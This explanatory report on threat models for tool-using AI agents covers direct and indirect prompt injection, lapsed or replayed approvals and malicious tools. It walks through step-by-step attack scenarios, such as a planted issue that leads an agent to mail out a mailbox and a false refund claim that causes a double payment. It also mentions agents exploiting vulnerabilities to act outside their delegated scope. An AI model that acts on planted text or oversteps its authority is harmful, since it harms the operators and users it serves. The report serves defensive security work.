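# How AI agents can be steered into unauthorized effects: a threat model covering prompts, retrieved content, tools and background runs

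## What counts as an unauthorized effect of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and that can call tools, such as functions for reading mail, editing files, paying an invoice or deploying a program. Unlike a chatbot without tools, which only produces text, an agent can change things outside itself. An *effect* is a lasting change or disclosure outside the agent, such as a sent message, a payment or a deployed build. An effect is *unauthorized* when no valid authorization covers it at the moment it happens, whatever the cause. For example, an attacker may have planted the text that led to the effect, or the permission may have lapsed while the agent was still working.

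### How an agent turns text into action

The language model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot itself send mail or deploy anything. The ordinary software around it, the *runtime*, assembles its input, executes its tool calls and stores approvals. One turn of the loop runs as follows.

1. The runtime assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model will read on this turn: the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and whatever earlier turns brought back, such as a web page or an email.
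2. The model proposes a tool call, a piece of structured text with a tool's name and its arguments (for instance "deploy", with a build number and a target server).
3. The runtime admits the call or refuses it.
4. A service, such as a mail server or a payment provider, carries out the call. The runtime adds the result to the context and the next turn begins.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a structured survey of attacks on agents, describes the same cycle, which repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. An outsider gets in at the first step. Agents read emails, issue comments, build logs and stored memories that an attacker can write or influence, and many systems put all of these into the same context from which the model proposes its next call, as *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out. Text that makes a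 model follow an attacker's aim is a *prompt injection*. A tool can therefore both require permission and bring in an attacker's text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs permission to read an inbox, which also supplies text from strangers.

In this constructed example, a small software company uses a release agent. The agent reads a shared mailbox and the issue tracker where users report bugs. It can send mail and deploy builds (packaged versions of the company's program) to the production servers. A timer starts a run every 30 minutes, whether or not anyone is at a keyboard. At 10:05, the agent's owner approves a single deployment, of build 41 to production. The build's tests are still running, so the agent leaves the deployment for a later run. At 10:20, the owner hears of a fault in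 build 41 and withdraws the approval. The timer starts the next run at 10:30.

What happens then depends on what the issues and the mail contain by 10:30, whether the runtime still has the approval stored, and whether the deployment service checks anything before it installs the build. Neither of the owner's decisions determines any of these.

### Proposing and admitting

An attacker can get the release agent to deploy a build through its ordinary tools only if the planted text leads the model to propose the call and the runtime then allows it. Santos-Grueiro counted these two steps separately. In one set of adversarial tests on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 196 of 300 proposals filled a protected field, such as the choice of tool or the approval status, with an unauthorized value. In archived tests of commercial models, 85 of 400 did. The checking component, or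 gate, stopped all of these proposals from becoming executed actions. A prompt that spelled out the policy lowered the counts to 67 of 300 and 0 of 400, so instructions to the model do change what it proposes. The test cases deliberately offered the models an unauthorized option, so these shares show how often the gate was needed in the tests, not how often attackers succeed in practice. The finding that no unauthorized proposal was executed also applies only to Santos-Grueiro's own gate under a fixed set of policies.

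Some widely used software does little at the admitting step unless a developer adds a check. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of two agent frameworks, LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company's services. All three restrict which tools or operations the agent may use, but none checks by default whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain's normal dispatch a fixed tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the framework ran it against a mock payment system. A separate check that compared the account with the operator's list refused the same call. The audit touched no live service, and developers who use these frameworks can install such a check themselves.

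A well-formed call can still be unauthorized. For example, an attacker's account number has the same format as the merchant's. Santos-Grueiro used 192 test cases to compare a gate that checks authority with schema validation, which only verifies that the fields exist and have the right types. With schema validation alone, unauthorized execution occurred in every case.

The word *proposing* obscures the difference between information, a decision and an action, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates with a refund. The model's text, "process the refund", is information. It becomes a decision when a planning component adopts it as the next step, and an action when a tool runs with credentials that can move money. Software that passes the model's text straight to the tool merges these stages and leaves no point at which the refund could be blocked. *Agentao* (2026),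 a runtime for tool-using agents, separates them by design. The model selects a tool, and the runtime determines whether the call runs and under what constraints.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proves that if a checker outside the model is deterministic, correctly implemented and in the path of every action, no sequence of model outputs can execute an action the checker denies. The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from these conditions. The model may still suggest harmful actions, and a checker with a bad rule will allow a bad call every time.

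### Grants, approvals and the commit point

A *grant* is a stored permission that the runtime can check a call against. A user, an owner or a policy issues it for an action or a class of actions. An *approval* is a person's decision that creates a grant. The owner's click at 10:05 is an approval, and the resulting record, "build 41, production", is a grant. The record stays until something removes it, and software consults it later. Policies can also create grants without anyone deciding the individual case, for example through a rule that the release agent may always write to the engineering list.

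Holding a credential is different from being authorized to act. The release agent's password for the deployment service authenticates the agent by proving that a request comes from it. The password doesn't show whether the owner wants build 41 in production, which is a question of authorization. Surapani and colleagues similarly point out that an agent may hold a valid access token and still lack delegated authority for a particular request.

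The *commit point* is the last moment at which a system can still withhold an effect. The deployment reaches it when the service switches production to the new build, and an email reaches it when the message leaves for a server outside the company's control. Before then, the agent can plan, draft, and ask for and receive permission without the effect occurring. An effect is authorized only if a valid grant covers that exact effect at its commit point, so an earlier approval is not enough by itself.

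### Permitted, successful and still unauthorized

Suppose that the grant covering a release agent's deployment of build 41 ends at 10:20. At 10:30 the agent finds the tests complete and, acting on the owner's earlier go-ahead, calls the deployment service. The service accepts the agent's credentials, confirms that the build has not changed since the request, installs it and returns a success message. The agent reports the task as done. Every check has passed, even though the grant ended before the deployment.

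A second paper, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), analyses a deployment of this kind and tests whether an ordinary agent benchmark would detect such a case. In the benchmark, τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests and a scorer compares the resulting database with the correct one. Santos-Grueiro took three of its tasks (an address change, a return and a cancellation), added a revocable permission held outside the database, and withdrew it immediately before the agent's first change. Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each ran the three tasks without a protective check. All twelve runs made the change without authority, and the official scorer gave all twelve full credit. A fifth, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, seldom finished a task; it made one unauthorized change, which also received full credit.

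These runs show a limitation of the scorer, which checks only the database and so cannot distinguish an authorized change from an unauthorized one. A high success rate on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the changes were authorized. The runs are not evidence that the models disobeyed, because the withdrawal came too late for them to see. When a status query returned notice of the withdrawal, the same four models withheld the change every time.

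The same thing can happen partway through a longer job. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the term *authorization drift* for cases where ordinary tool permissions still allow a pending step, but the authorization inherited from earlier steps no longer justifies it.

This use of "unauthorized" predates AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined it as contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information, and "possibly even contrary to the constraints supposedly enforced by the system". By this definition, an act can be unauthorized without breaking any rule the system enforces, though breaking one makes it worse. They added that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, which also fits an agent with valid credentials.

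### The confused deputy and other older ideas

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an incident on a timesharing system he worked with, a large computer that many customers shared. Its compiler, the program that translated customers' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

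No component had broken a rule. Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the customer who invoked it, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. He also considered the obvious fixes, but a ban on output to the system directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive file names would need revision with every new file. He favoured *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and carry permission to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so they could not direct output to the billing file unless they had rights to it.

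The release agent is a deputy in this sense. A stranger who files an issue has no right to deploy anything, but the agent does, and the stranger's text may steer how the agent uses that right. The agent has one disadvantage compared with Hardy's compiler, which received the customer's file name through a parameter meant for it. A model reads the owner's request and the stranger's text in one context, and the call it emits carries no reliable mark of which of them supplied an argument. Santos-Grueiro calls the result *authority laundering* in the paper on execution integrity. The agent may properly learn from a build log which file failed, but text in the log should not be able to mark a change as approved.

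Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection, and three of them recur throughout work on agents. *Least privilege* means that every program and user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. A release agent without permission to delete servers cannot delete them, whatever it reads. The principle does not prevent misuse of the deployment right, because the job requires that right. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. For an agent, every protected effect has to pass through the component that checks it, so a command-line tool that can reach the deployment service by another route defeats the check. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless it finds a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in such a mechanism usually blocks something legitimate, which people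 notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed. A system *fails closed* if it refuses an action when the evidence needed to authorize it is missing.

In their discussion of complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder advised suspicion of proposals to save time by storing the results of authority checks, because a change of authority has to reach every stored result. They also raised the case of an owner who revokes access to a file while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may cause severe disruption. The underlying weakness is now called *time of check to time of use*. A check passes, the facts change, and the action goes ahead based on the old result. The release agent's action was approved at 10:05 and ran at 10:30,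 which left enough time for an owner to change her mind or for someone else to alter what she had approved.

### What a threat model contains

Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorized use a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets it would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. A threat model makes the task finite by specifying what the defender protects, what the attacker can do, which parts are trusted, what counts as a successful attack, and what the claim does not cover. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) contains a compact threat model, shown here beside a first version for the release agent.

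| Part | *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* | Release agent (constructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Tools with side effects, such as sending mail, deleting files or running shell commands | The production servers, outgoing mail, the contents of the mailbox |
| Attacker capabilities | Five levels, from naive injected text to complete control of the model | At the least, filing an issue or sending an email |
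| Trusted parts | The monitor, the policy, the tools' code, the tracker that labels untrusted data, the approval channel | The approval store, the check before deployment, the deployment service |
| Attacker's goal | An executed call that differs from what the user's request authorizes | A deployment, message or disclosure that no valid grant covers |
| Exclusions | Compromise of the trusted parts, covert channels, denial of service | Compromise of the trusted parts |

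The release agent's list of exclusions is shorter because its threat model has to cover denial of service, meaning the blocking or slowing of a system. A delay alone can cause an unauthorized effect. If an attacker delays the owner's withdrawal message from 10:20 to 10:40, build 41 goes into production despite the withdrawal.

The trusted parts form the *trusted computing base*, the components whose correct behaviour a security claim depends on. A small base is better because people must inspect each component and keep it correct. Published threat models differ on whether to include the language model. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), but also tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Mellafe Zuvic and *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* both leave the model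 out. The strongest attacker in the latter controls the model outright and tries every attack in the test library, including flooding the user with approval requests.

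## What is the attacker assumed to control, and what is trusted?

A security claim about an agent applies only to the kind of attacker it assumes. Some published threat models assume an attacker who can do no more than plant a misleading paragraph on a web page. Others assume one who writes every tool call the agent proposes and can intercept its messages. A defence that works against the weaker attacker may fail against the stronger one, so a report has to state its assumptions about the attacker before any test result.

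### From planted text to intercepted messages

The weakest attacker can influence a run only by planting text beforehand. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), this attacker can use any one of six surfaces: skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task), tool descriptions, tool results, memory, existing files and newly created files. The attacker can rehearse on the same agent product or a similar one, revising the text after every failure, but cannot change the text or watch what happens once the run starts.

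This attacker is stronger than it sounds because it can rehearse. Liu and colleagues automated this rehearsal against two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and confirmed 479 attacks across eight workflows. They kept only the attacks that succeeded, so the number doesn't measure how often attempts succeed. In one case, an agent was processing refunds for a shop when it received a tool response with an added claim that an earlier refund had bounced. The agent compared the order, amount and payee with genuine records, found that they matched, and paid $3,612.59 a second time.

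A stronger attacker watches the agent and adjusts the text in response. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes a similar attacker, who cannot see what goes into or out of the model but can tamper with data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls, such as a website's visitor statistics after the agent has searched the web. The paper does not describe an attacker revising an attack partway through a run, but these observations are what an attacker would need to do so. A stranger who emails the release agent and gets a reply can use it to write a more effective email before the next run, half an hour later.

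An attacker who supplies a tool can cause harm through its code without having to persuade the model of anything. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls the code of one or more tools. Such a tool looks ordinary, but its description may be false, and the harmful code may run only for certain inputs or in certain environments. The tool's author can also plant text in its results. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, treats a compromised tool as both malicious code and a route for prompt injection.

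*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) assumes an attacker who "may fully control the planner, agent, and subagents" and can propose any well-formed call. It therefore does not rely on the model behaving well. Whether the model would resist a particular email does not matter, because the attacker is already assumed to have the control that the email was meant to gain.

The strongest attackers also interfere with the traffic between components. Tong and colleagues assume an attacker who can steal and replay protocol messages, race one request against another, crash processes and make responses disappear. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026), which describes a system that guards changes to cloud infrastructure, assumes an attacker who has taken over the agent's software, intercepts network packets, and can alter the target between approval and action. This attacker might reuse a certificate,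 or attach one issued for restarting a service to a request that deletes a database. Santos-Grueiro, in the paper on temporary authority, assumes an attacker with a narrower power over timing, who can delay or reorder a workflow after the agent has seen a valid approval. This attacker also controls web pages, tool output and messages from other agents.

Other threat models sort attackers by position. Dehghantanha distinguishes unprivileged outsiders, content providers, supply-chain attackers, insiders and compromised services. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) has a similar list that includes malicious agents working alongside honest ones. Position alone does not determine what an attacker can do, so Tallam also specifies their abilities. These attackers may inject content, manipulate tool output and replay credentials, but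 they cannot forge a signature without the key.

### What stays trusted

All of these threat models exempt some components from attack, and they disagree about which ones.

| Threat model | The model and its instructions | Tools | Approvals and clocks | The checking component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Trusted, as are the user's messages | Descriptions trusted, outside data not | Not covered | A policy engine outside the model |
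| Liu and colleagues | Task and core instructions trusted; the model may follow planted text | Code trusted, descriptions not | Permission enforcement trusted | A trusted auditor that is itself a language model |
| Ravindran and Deochake | Weights and serving software trusted | Neither code nor descriptions trusted | Not covered | Trusted |
| Santos-Grueiro | Not trusted | Responses not trusted | Issuers trusted; clock error bounded where two services share an approval | Trusted, with the service that applies the effect |
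| He and Yu | Not trusted | The cloud platform's own access controls trusted | Signing keys and revocation service trusted; no clock listed | Trusted, with its ledger |
| Tong and colleagues | Not trusted | The component holding the credentials trusted | Approval screen, signing key and clock trusted | Trusted, with its database |

Threat models differ on whether to trust tool descriptions. Costa and colleagues trust them, Liu and colleagues count them among six attack surfaces, and Ravindran and Deochake expect some to be deceptive. Costa and colleagues' guarantees therefore don't apply to an agent whose owner installs third-party plugins, unless someone has vetted the descriptions first.

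Trusting user messages is reasonable when the user types into a window that nobody else can write to. But the release agent reads a shared mailbox, which may contain a stranger's instructions as well as the owner's. To trust the owner's messages, the company needs a separate channel for them, or a way to verify the sender that doesn't depend on the model's reading of the email.

Approvals that expire depend on accurate clocks. Santos-Grueiro calculates how long an approval stays usable when one service issues it and another consumes it. If the approval's lifetime is τ and each clock may be wrong by up to ε, someone can still use it up to τ + 2ε after issue. With a lifetime of 60 seconds and clocks accurate to one second, that is 62 seconds. An attacker who can set a clock back is not bound by this limit. He and Yu list no clock among their trusted components, but their system depends on one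 because their broker compares the time of each request with the certificate's validity period.

All six exclude attacks on the component that makes the decision. This exclusion is easier to accept for a short program with fixed rules than for Liu and colleagues' auditor, a language model that reads the agent's history, including whatever the attacker planted there. As the auditor, Claude Sonnet 5 blocked about 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6 to 8% of the others. The attackers had not written their text to fool the auditor, because the threat model excludes attacks on it.

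A trusted checker must also be impossible to bypass. Under He and Yu's requirements, no agent may hold standing credentials for production. Tong and colleagues require an inventory of every credential, process and network route that could cause a protected effect. Their prototype checked all 39 items on its list, but it does not search for routes missing from the list.

Most of these systems also guarantee only that wrong effects are prevented, not that the right ones happen on time. Tong and colleagues exclude denial of service, and their system counts a revocation only from the moment its database records it. If an attacker delays a revocation on its way to the database, the check runs as if the owner had not revoked anything. An owner who depends on prompt revocation therefore also has to trust the path from her keyboard to the database.

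### The weakest capability for each goal

What an attacker needs to control depends on the goal and on the system's checks. Suppose the release agent's checks are weak. The runtime looks for any stored deployment approval, but doesn't compare build numbers or mark approvals as used. It deletes an approval only when the owner's withdrawal message arrives. The agent can send mail without approval, and the deployment service checks only the agent's credentials.

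The table gives the attacker one capability at a time. "Enough" means the capability can produce the result by itself, provided the model does what the attacker wants at any step that depends on it. "Weakest" marks the least demanding capability that is enough, and "sometimes" marks one that works only under a further condition. Interception here means copying, withholding and resending messages without altering them.

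| Capability | One-off effect | Substitution | Replay | Stale reuse | Revocation suppression | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting content | Weakest | Sometimes | Weakest | Weakest | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Shaping arguments | Enough | Weakest | No | No | No | No |
| Writing memory or schedules | Enough | Sometimes | Enough | Enough | Sometimes | Weakest |
| Altering plugin state | Enough | Enough | Enough | Enough | Sometimes | Enough |
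| Controlling timing | No | No | Enough | Enough | Weakest | No |
| Intercepting messages | No | No | Enough | Enough | Enough | No |

To cause a *one-off effect*, a stranger files an issue whose text leads the agent to email the mailbox's contents to an outside address. The runtime does not require approval, so only the model's judgement can stop the email.

*Substitution* means replacing the approved action with a different one. The owner approved build 41, and the attacker wants build 39, which has a known security hole. The attacker needs to control only one argument, the build number. The attacker can change it with planted text only if the agent takes the number from something the attacker can edit, such as a field in the issue tracker. If the runtime compared the number with the approval, the attacker would have to change what "build 41" refers to, for example by altering the plugin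 that fetches builds.

*Replay* means presenting an authorization again after the use it was meant for. Suppose the agent deploys build 41 and the team later goes back to build 40. A planted report that the deployment of 41 never finished can lead the agent to repeat it, and the old approval, still in the store, would authorize it. The bounced-refund attack worked similarly. Marking approvals as used would defeat the planted report. The attacker would then have to copy the request after it had passed the runtime's check and send it again to the deployment service, which cannot distinguish a copy from the original.

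*Stale reuse* means acting on a stored authorization after the facts behind it have changed, whether or not anyone has used it before. For example, the owner may have approved build 41 because it is compatible with the current database, which a colleague then upgrades at 10:25. The 10:30 run deploys the build anyway, without any attacker involved. An attacker could cause this deliberately by planting a reminder that an approved deployment is still outstanding.

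*Revocation suppression* means keeping a withdrawal from stopping the effect. An attacker can do this by delaying the owner's message until after the 10:30 run, without access to the model, its text or its tools. Planted text doesn't work here because the runtime deletes the record when the message arrives, and text cannot undo the deletion. It would work if the withdrawal were only an email for the model to interpret, because a second email could explain it away. Changing the schedule helps the attacker only if it starts a run after the owner sends the message and before the runtime receives it.

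*Persistence* means influence that outlasts the original text. A malicious issue can steer every run while it stays open, but its influence ends when someone deletes it, unless the agent has saved a note from it in memory. The Frontier Model Forum describes an agent that carries a false premise forward indefinitely, even after the source is gone. If the agent is allowed to save notes from what it reads, a stranger's email can become a memory entry, so an attacker who can only plant content can still achieve persistence.

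### The lists from OWASP, MITRE and NIST

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of ways an application built on a language model can go wrong. Dehghantanha cites its entry "Unbounded Consumption" for attacks that run up an agent's bills, and "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" for flaws in the index an agent searches. ATLAS, from the American research organization MITRE, instead catalogues what attackers do. One of its techniques is prompt self-replication, in which planted text causes the agent to copy it into later sessions.

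The Frontier Model Forum recommends documents that NIST, the American standards institute, wrote for defenders. They cover security controls, secure software development and digital identity, and the Forum considers them still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent. In Tallam's summary, NIST's zero-trust architecture grants no trust based on network location and checks every access against policy. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, applied to a company's network.

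An email that plants a note in the release agent's memory could appear as a risk in the first list, a technique in the second and a missing control in the third. A delayed withdrawal is harder to place. Dehghantanha built a taxonomy of attacks on agents that maps onto OWASP and ATLAS. Its table lists eight entry points, from prompts to the supply chain, but not control over timing or the interception of messages. Its seven attacker goals include data theft, fraud and persistence, but not the use of a lapsed approval. A team working through this table row by row would find the planted email and the malicious plugin, but could easily miss the delayed withdrawal.

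### The dispute over a hostile model

People disagree about trusting the model partly because "trust" can mean either that nobody has tampered with the model's weights or that the model will propose only what its user wants. Costa and colleagues trust the model in the first sense, but note that models misread their users and make needless tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. The remaining disagreement is about whether a defence may count on the model to refuse at least some attacks.

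Recent measurements give some support for trusting the model to resist attacks. Tong and colleagues ran two models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted attacks. Without protection, DeepSeek V4 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 1 of 144 attacked runs and Qwen3 Max in 7. Spotlighting, a technique that marks untrusted text so the model can recognize it, brought DeepSeek to 0 of 144 while it still completed 41 of 48 ordinary tasks, as many as without protection. AID-Guard, which assumes a fully hostile model, also reached 0 of 144, but DeepSeek then completed only 20 of the 48 tasks, so Spotlighting looks better on these numbers alone.

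Tong and colleagues told Qwen3 Max to issue the attacker's calls in 44 cases and counted how many ended in harm. The ranking changed once the model no longer refused those calls.

| Protection, 44 forced attacks | Unsafe effects |
|---|---|
| None | 42 |
| CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data from steering the program | 38 |
| Spotlighting | 29 |
| Progent, which applies privilege rules to tool calls | 14 |
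| AID-Guard | 0 |

The test is artificial and favours AID-Guard, the paper's own system, which received the benchmark's correct calls as its list of approved actions. No real user could supply such an exact list. The other defences ran through a common adapter, so the CaMeL result in particular is weak evidence of how CaMeL performs in its intended setting, where it builds the plan from the trusted request alone. Still, the test shows that Spotlighting's perfect score depended on a model that mostly declined to attack.

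The value of a low failure rate also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The release agent runs 48 times a day. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 144 chance of success, an attacker would have about a 28% chance of succeeding at least once within a day. Repeating the same email would not produce independent attempts, but a determined attacker would change the email between runs. Liu and colleagues found their 479 attacks by revising failed ones.

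AID-Guard makes the agent less useful, but that loss does not follow directly from distrusting the model. Tong and colleagues traced 38 tasks that failed with AID-Guard and succeeded without it. In 33 of them, the agent called an approved function with arguments that did not match the approved ones. The rule required an exact match, and each approved entry could be used only once. In a later run, they let arguments vary within a type and allowed three uses per entry. DeepSeek completed 22 of 48 tasks instead of 12, and Qwen3 Max completed 26 instead of 17. There were no unsafe effects in any of the 864 attacked runs across all the settings they compared. The models' output varies from run to run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

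Other systems lost less usefulness. According to Tallam, an agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. With GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues' system completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same kind of policy enforcement. Santos-Grueiro's gate, which also treats the agent as untrusted, refused no legitimate writes in the clean runs of 18 service tasks. It checked whether a current approval covered each write, and in those runs one did.

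The case for assuming a hostile model is therefore strongest where an effect is serious and the approval can be stated precisely. A program can check an approval such as "Build 41 to production" against the request, but "Answer routine questions from customers" is vague and hard to check. A rule strict enough to stop every bad reply would also stop many good ones, so for such tasks the company still depends on the model's judgement and on limits to what the agent can reach. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises against relying on attack detection alone and doubts that fixed controls by themselves strike the right balance between security and use.

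### When there is no attacker

In *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and Karp describe how systems can work as designed, with no intruder, and still act without authority. For example, a credential may remain valid after the job it was issued for has ended, or a system may carry on because it could not complete a check. The three argue that people used to close some of these gaps without noticing; a person who loses authority partway through a task stops, but an agent may have no procedure for stopping.

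Santos-Grueiro observed this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each fixed two old bugs in a software library twice, with instructions to publish the result. After the agent had read its approval to publish to production, the owner withdrew it without telling the agent. When the release service checked only the state of the code repository, all 12 runs published code to production, and the code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval at publication, no run published to production. Eleven of the 12 then published to a test environment, as instructed and with separate approval, and the other stopped.

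A filter for malicious text would have found nothing in these runs, because they contained none. An attack success rate would not count them either, since nobody attacked. The check at publication worked because it tested whether the approval was still valid. That test is the same whether an attacker, a slow network or a change of mind has made the approval obsolete.

Agents can also exceed their authority more actively. Bucci and colleagues mention documented cases in which an agent found and exploited a vulnerability to act outside its delegated scope. Such an agent chooses its own tool calls and may look for a way around the check. The company then faces much of what Tong and colleagues assume, even though no outsider has hijacked the model. This is a reason to keep the release agent's approval store and production credentials where the agent cannot write to them, even if no stranger can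 reach its mailbox.

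## How do prompts and retrieved content steer an agent?

The weakest attacker in the threat models above can only write text that an agent will later read. That text can still determine which tool the agent calls and with what arguments, because a language model receives its instructions and data in the same form.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. When a web shop looks up a customer's name, the program can send the database the query and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate input for data. The runtime turns the whole context into one sequence of *tokens*, the word fragments a model works with, and the model predicts what comes next from all of them.

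Developers put tags around each stretch of text to show its *role*, such as system, user or tool, and train the model to rank system and user text above text from tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary. The tags are part of the model's input, like the text they label, and the ranking is a learned tendency that can fail on text unlike the training examples.

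An agent can be steered through *role confusion*, in which the model treats text from a low-privilege source as if it came from a higher-privilege one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that the degree of this confusion predicted which attacks would succeed, including standard injections against agents. A model may also recognize a web page as tool output and still follow the instructions in it. The two failures look identical from outside because the agent follows the page's instructions in both cases.

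### From a planted issue to a proposed call

Take the release agent again, and a stranger who wants the shared mailbox's contents sent to an outside address.

1. The stranger files a bug report. Most of it describes a plausible fault, but one paragraph presents forwarding related mail to a certain address as a normal part of handling such reports.
2. At 10:30 the timer starts a run, and the agent asks the issue tracker for new issues. The tracker works correctly and returns the stranger's text.
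3. The runtime adds the text to the context, tagged as tool output.
4. The model takes the paragraph as part of the job and proposes a search of the mailbox. The runtime allows the search, which changes nothing, and adds the mail to the context.
5. The model proposes a call to the mail tool, with the stranger's address as the recipient and the retrieved mail as the body.

The attack needs a source that the stranger can write to and the agent will read, a model that acts on the text, and tools that can produce the effect. It doesn't need a fault in the tracker or the mail tool. Dehghantanha describes the same attack on a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks it to set up a popular project, the project's README contains an instruction for the assistant to download and run a program, and the assistant does so.

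The planted texts that work on better-defended models tend to present the attacker's action as something the user's task requires, such as a validation step that has to come first. A model that tries hard to finish its task is then more likely to comply. These texts are now a greater worry than crude commands to ignore all earlier instructions.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a *direct* injection, the attacker writes to the agent. A customer might try to talk a shop's support agent into a refund that the shop's rules forbid. In an *indirect* injection, the attacker places text where the agent will find it while working for someone else, who may never see that text.

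Perez and Ribeiro described direct attacks in 2022, and Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect attacks a year later in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) recounts that Greshake's team hid instructions in content that an application would retrieve, and that the model followed those instructions once they entered its context.

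Indirect injection succeeded far more often than direct attempts in an early large competition. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their policies. Direct attempts succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. For prohibited actions, as opposed to prohibited text or leaks, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Newer models have replaced those tested, so the absolute rates are out of date, but the difference between them shows why attention moved from chat messages to the material an agent reads.

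The channels differ in what the attacker needs. An attacker using email needs only an address, provided the agent opens messages from strangers. A web page works only if the agent visits it, but the attacker doesn't need to own the site, because a comment or advertisement on a legitimate page can carry the text. Documents often reach the model through a search index that selects passages resembling the user's question, so the attacker has to write a passage that resembles a likely question. A legitimate tool can return text written by a stranger in an ordinary field, such as a product review or the note on a payment. A malicious tool can also mislead the model through its own description, which the next section covers. Text that the agent saves to memory can reappear in later runs.

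A user may not notice that an agent has been steered. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A spoofed marketing message leads the assistant to mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its tidy summary, and the user misses the deadline.

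### False information without instructions

An attacker can also steer an agent by lying to it, without giving it any instructions. In the bounced-refund attack by Liu and colleagues, the planted text only made a false claim, and the agent drew the conclusion itself. The agent checked genuine records and found nothing wrong, because the lie was about whether the money had reached the customer.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can use such text. An agent that copies an amount from a payment record is using data in the ordinary way the task requires. If it pays again because the record lists the customer as still unpaid, it is using the record to decide what to do. The same sentence can serve both purposes, so its origin alone doesn't show whether the agent has misused it. When Liu and colleagues tested a rule that blocked any action drawing on a source an attacker could reach,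 it stopped 84 to 100% of the harmless actions.

A forged comment saying that build 41 has passed its tests would be enough to make the release agent deploy early. A filter that looks for commands would miss the comment because it contains none. Someone can catch the lie by checking the comment against a record the attacker cannot edit, in this case the test system's own result. The auditor also misses false data when nothing else it can see contradicts that data.

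### How AgentDojo measures an attack

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became the standard test for indirect injection. Each of its four simulated settings has its own tools and stored data. Its first version had 97 *user tasks*, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a separate set of *injection tasks*, the attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gave 629 attack cases.

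In each case, the benchmark puts the attacker's text into data that the agent will read while doing the user's task. After the run, ordinary program code inspects the simulated world to check whether the user's task is complete and whether the attacker's goal has been achieved. An attack counts as successful only if the attacker's goal has been achieved, so an agent that gets confused or stops work fails the user's task but not the security test. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attack succeeds.

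This rule measures effects, which makes it stricter than checking whether the model mentioned the planted text. But the result depends on which planted text the tester uses. AgentDojo came with fixed attacks, and a developer can train or adjust a model until those attacks fail.

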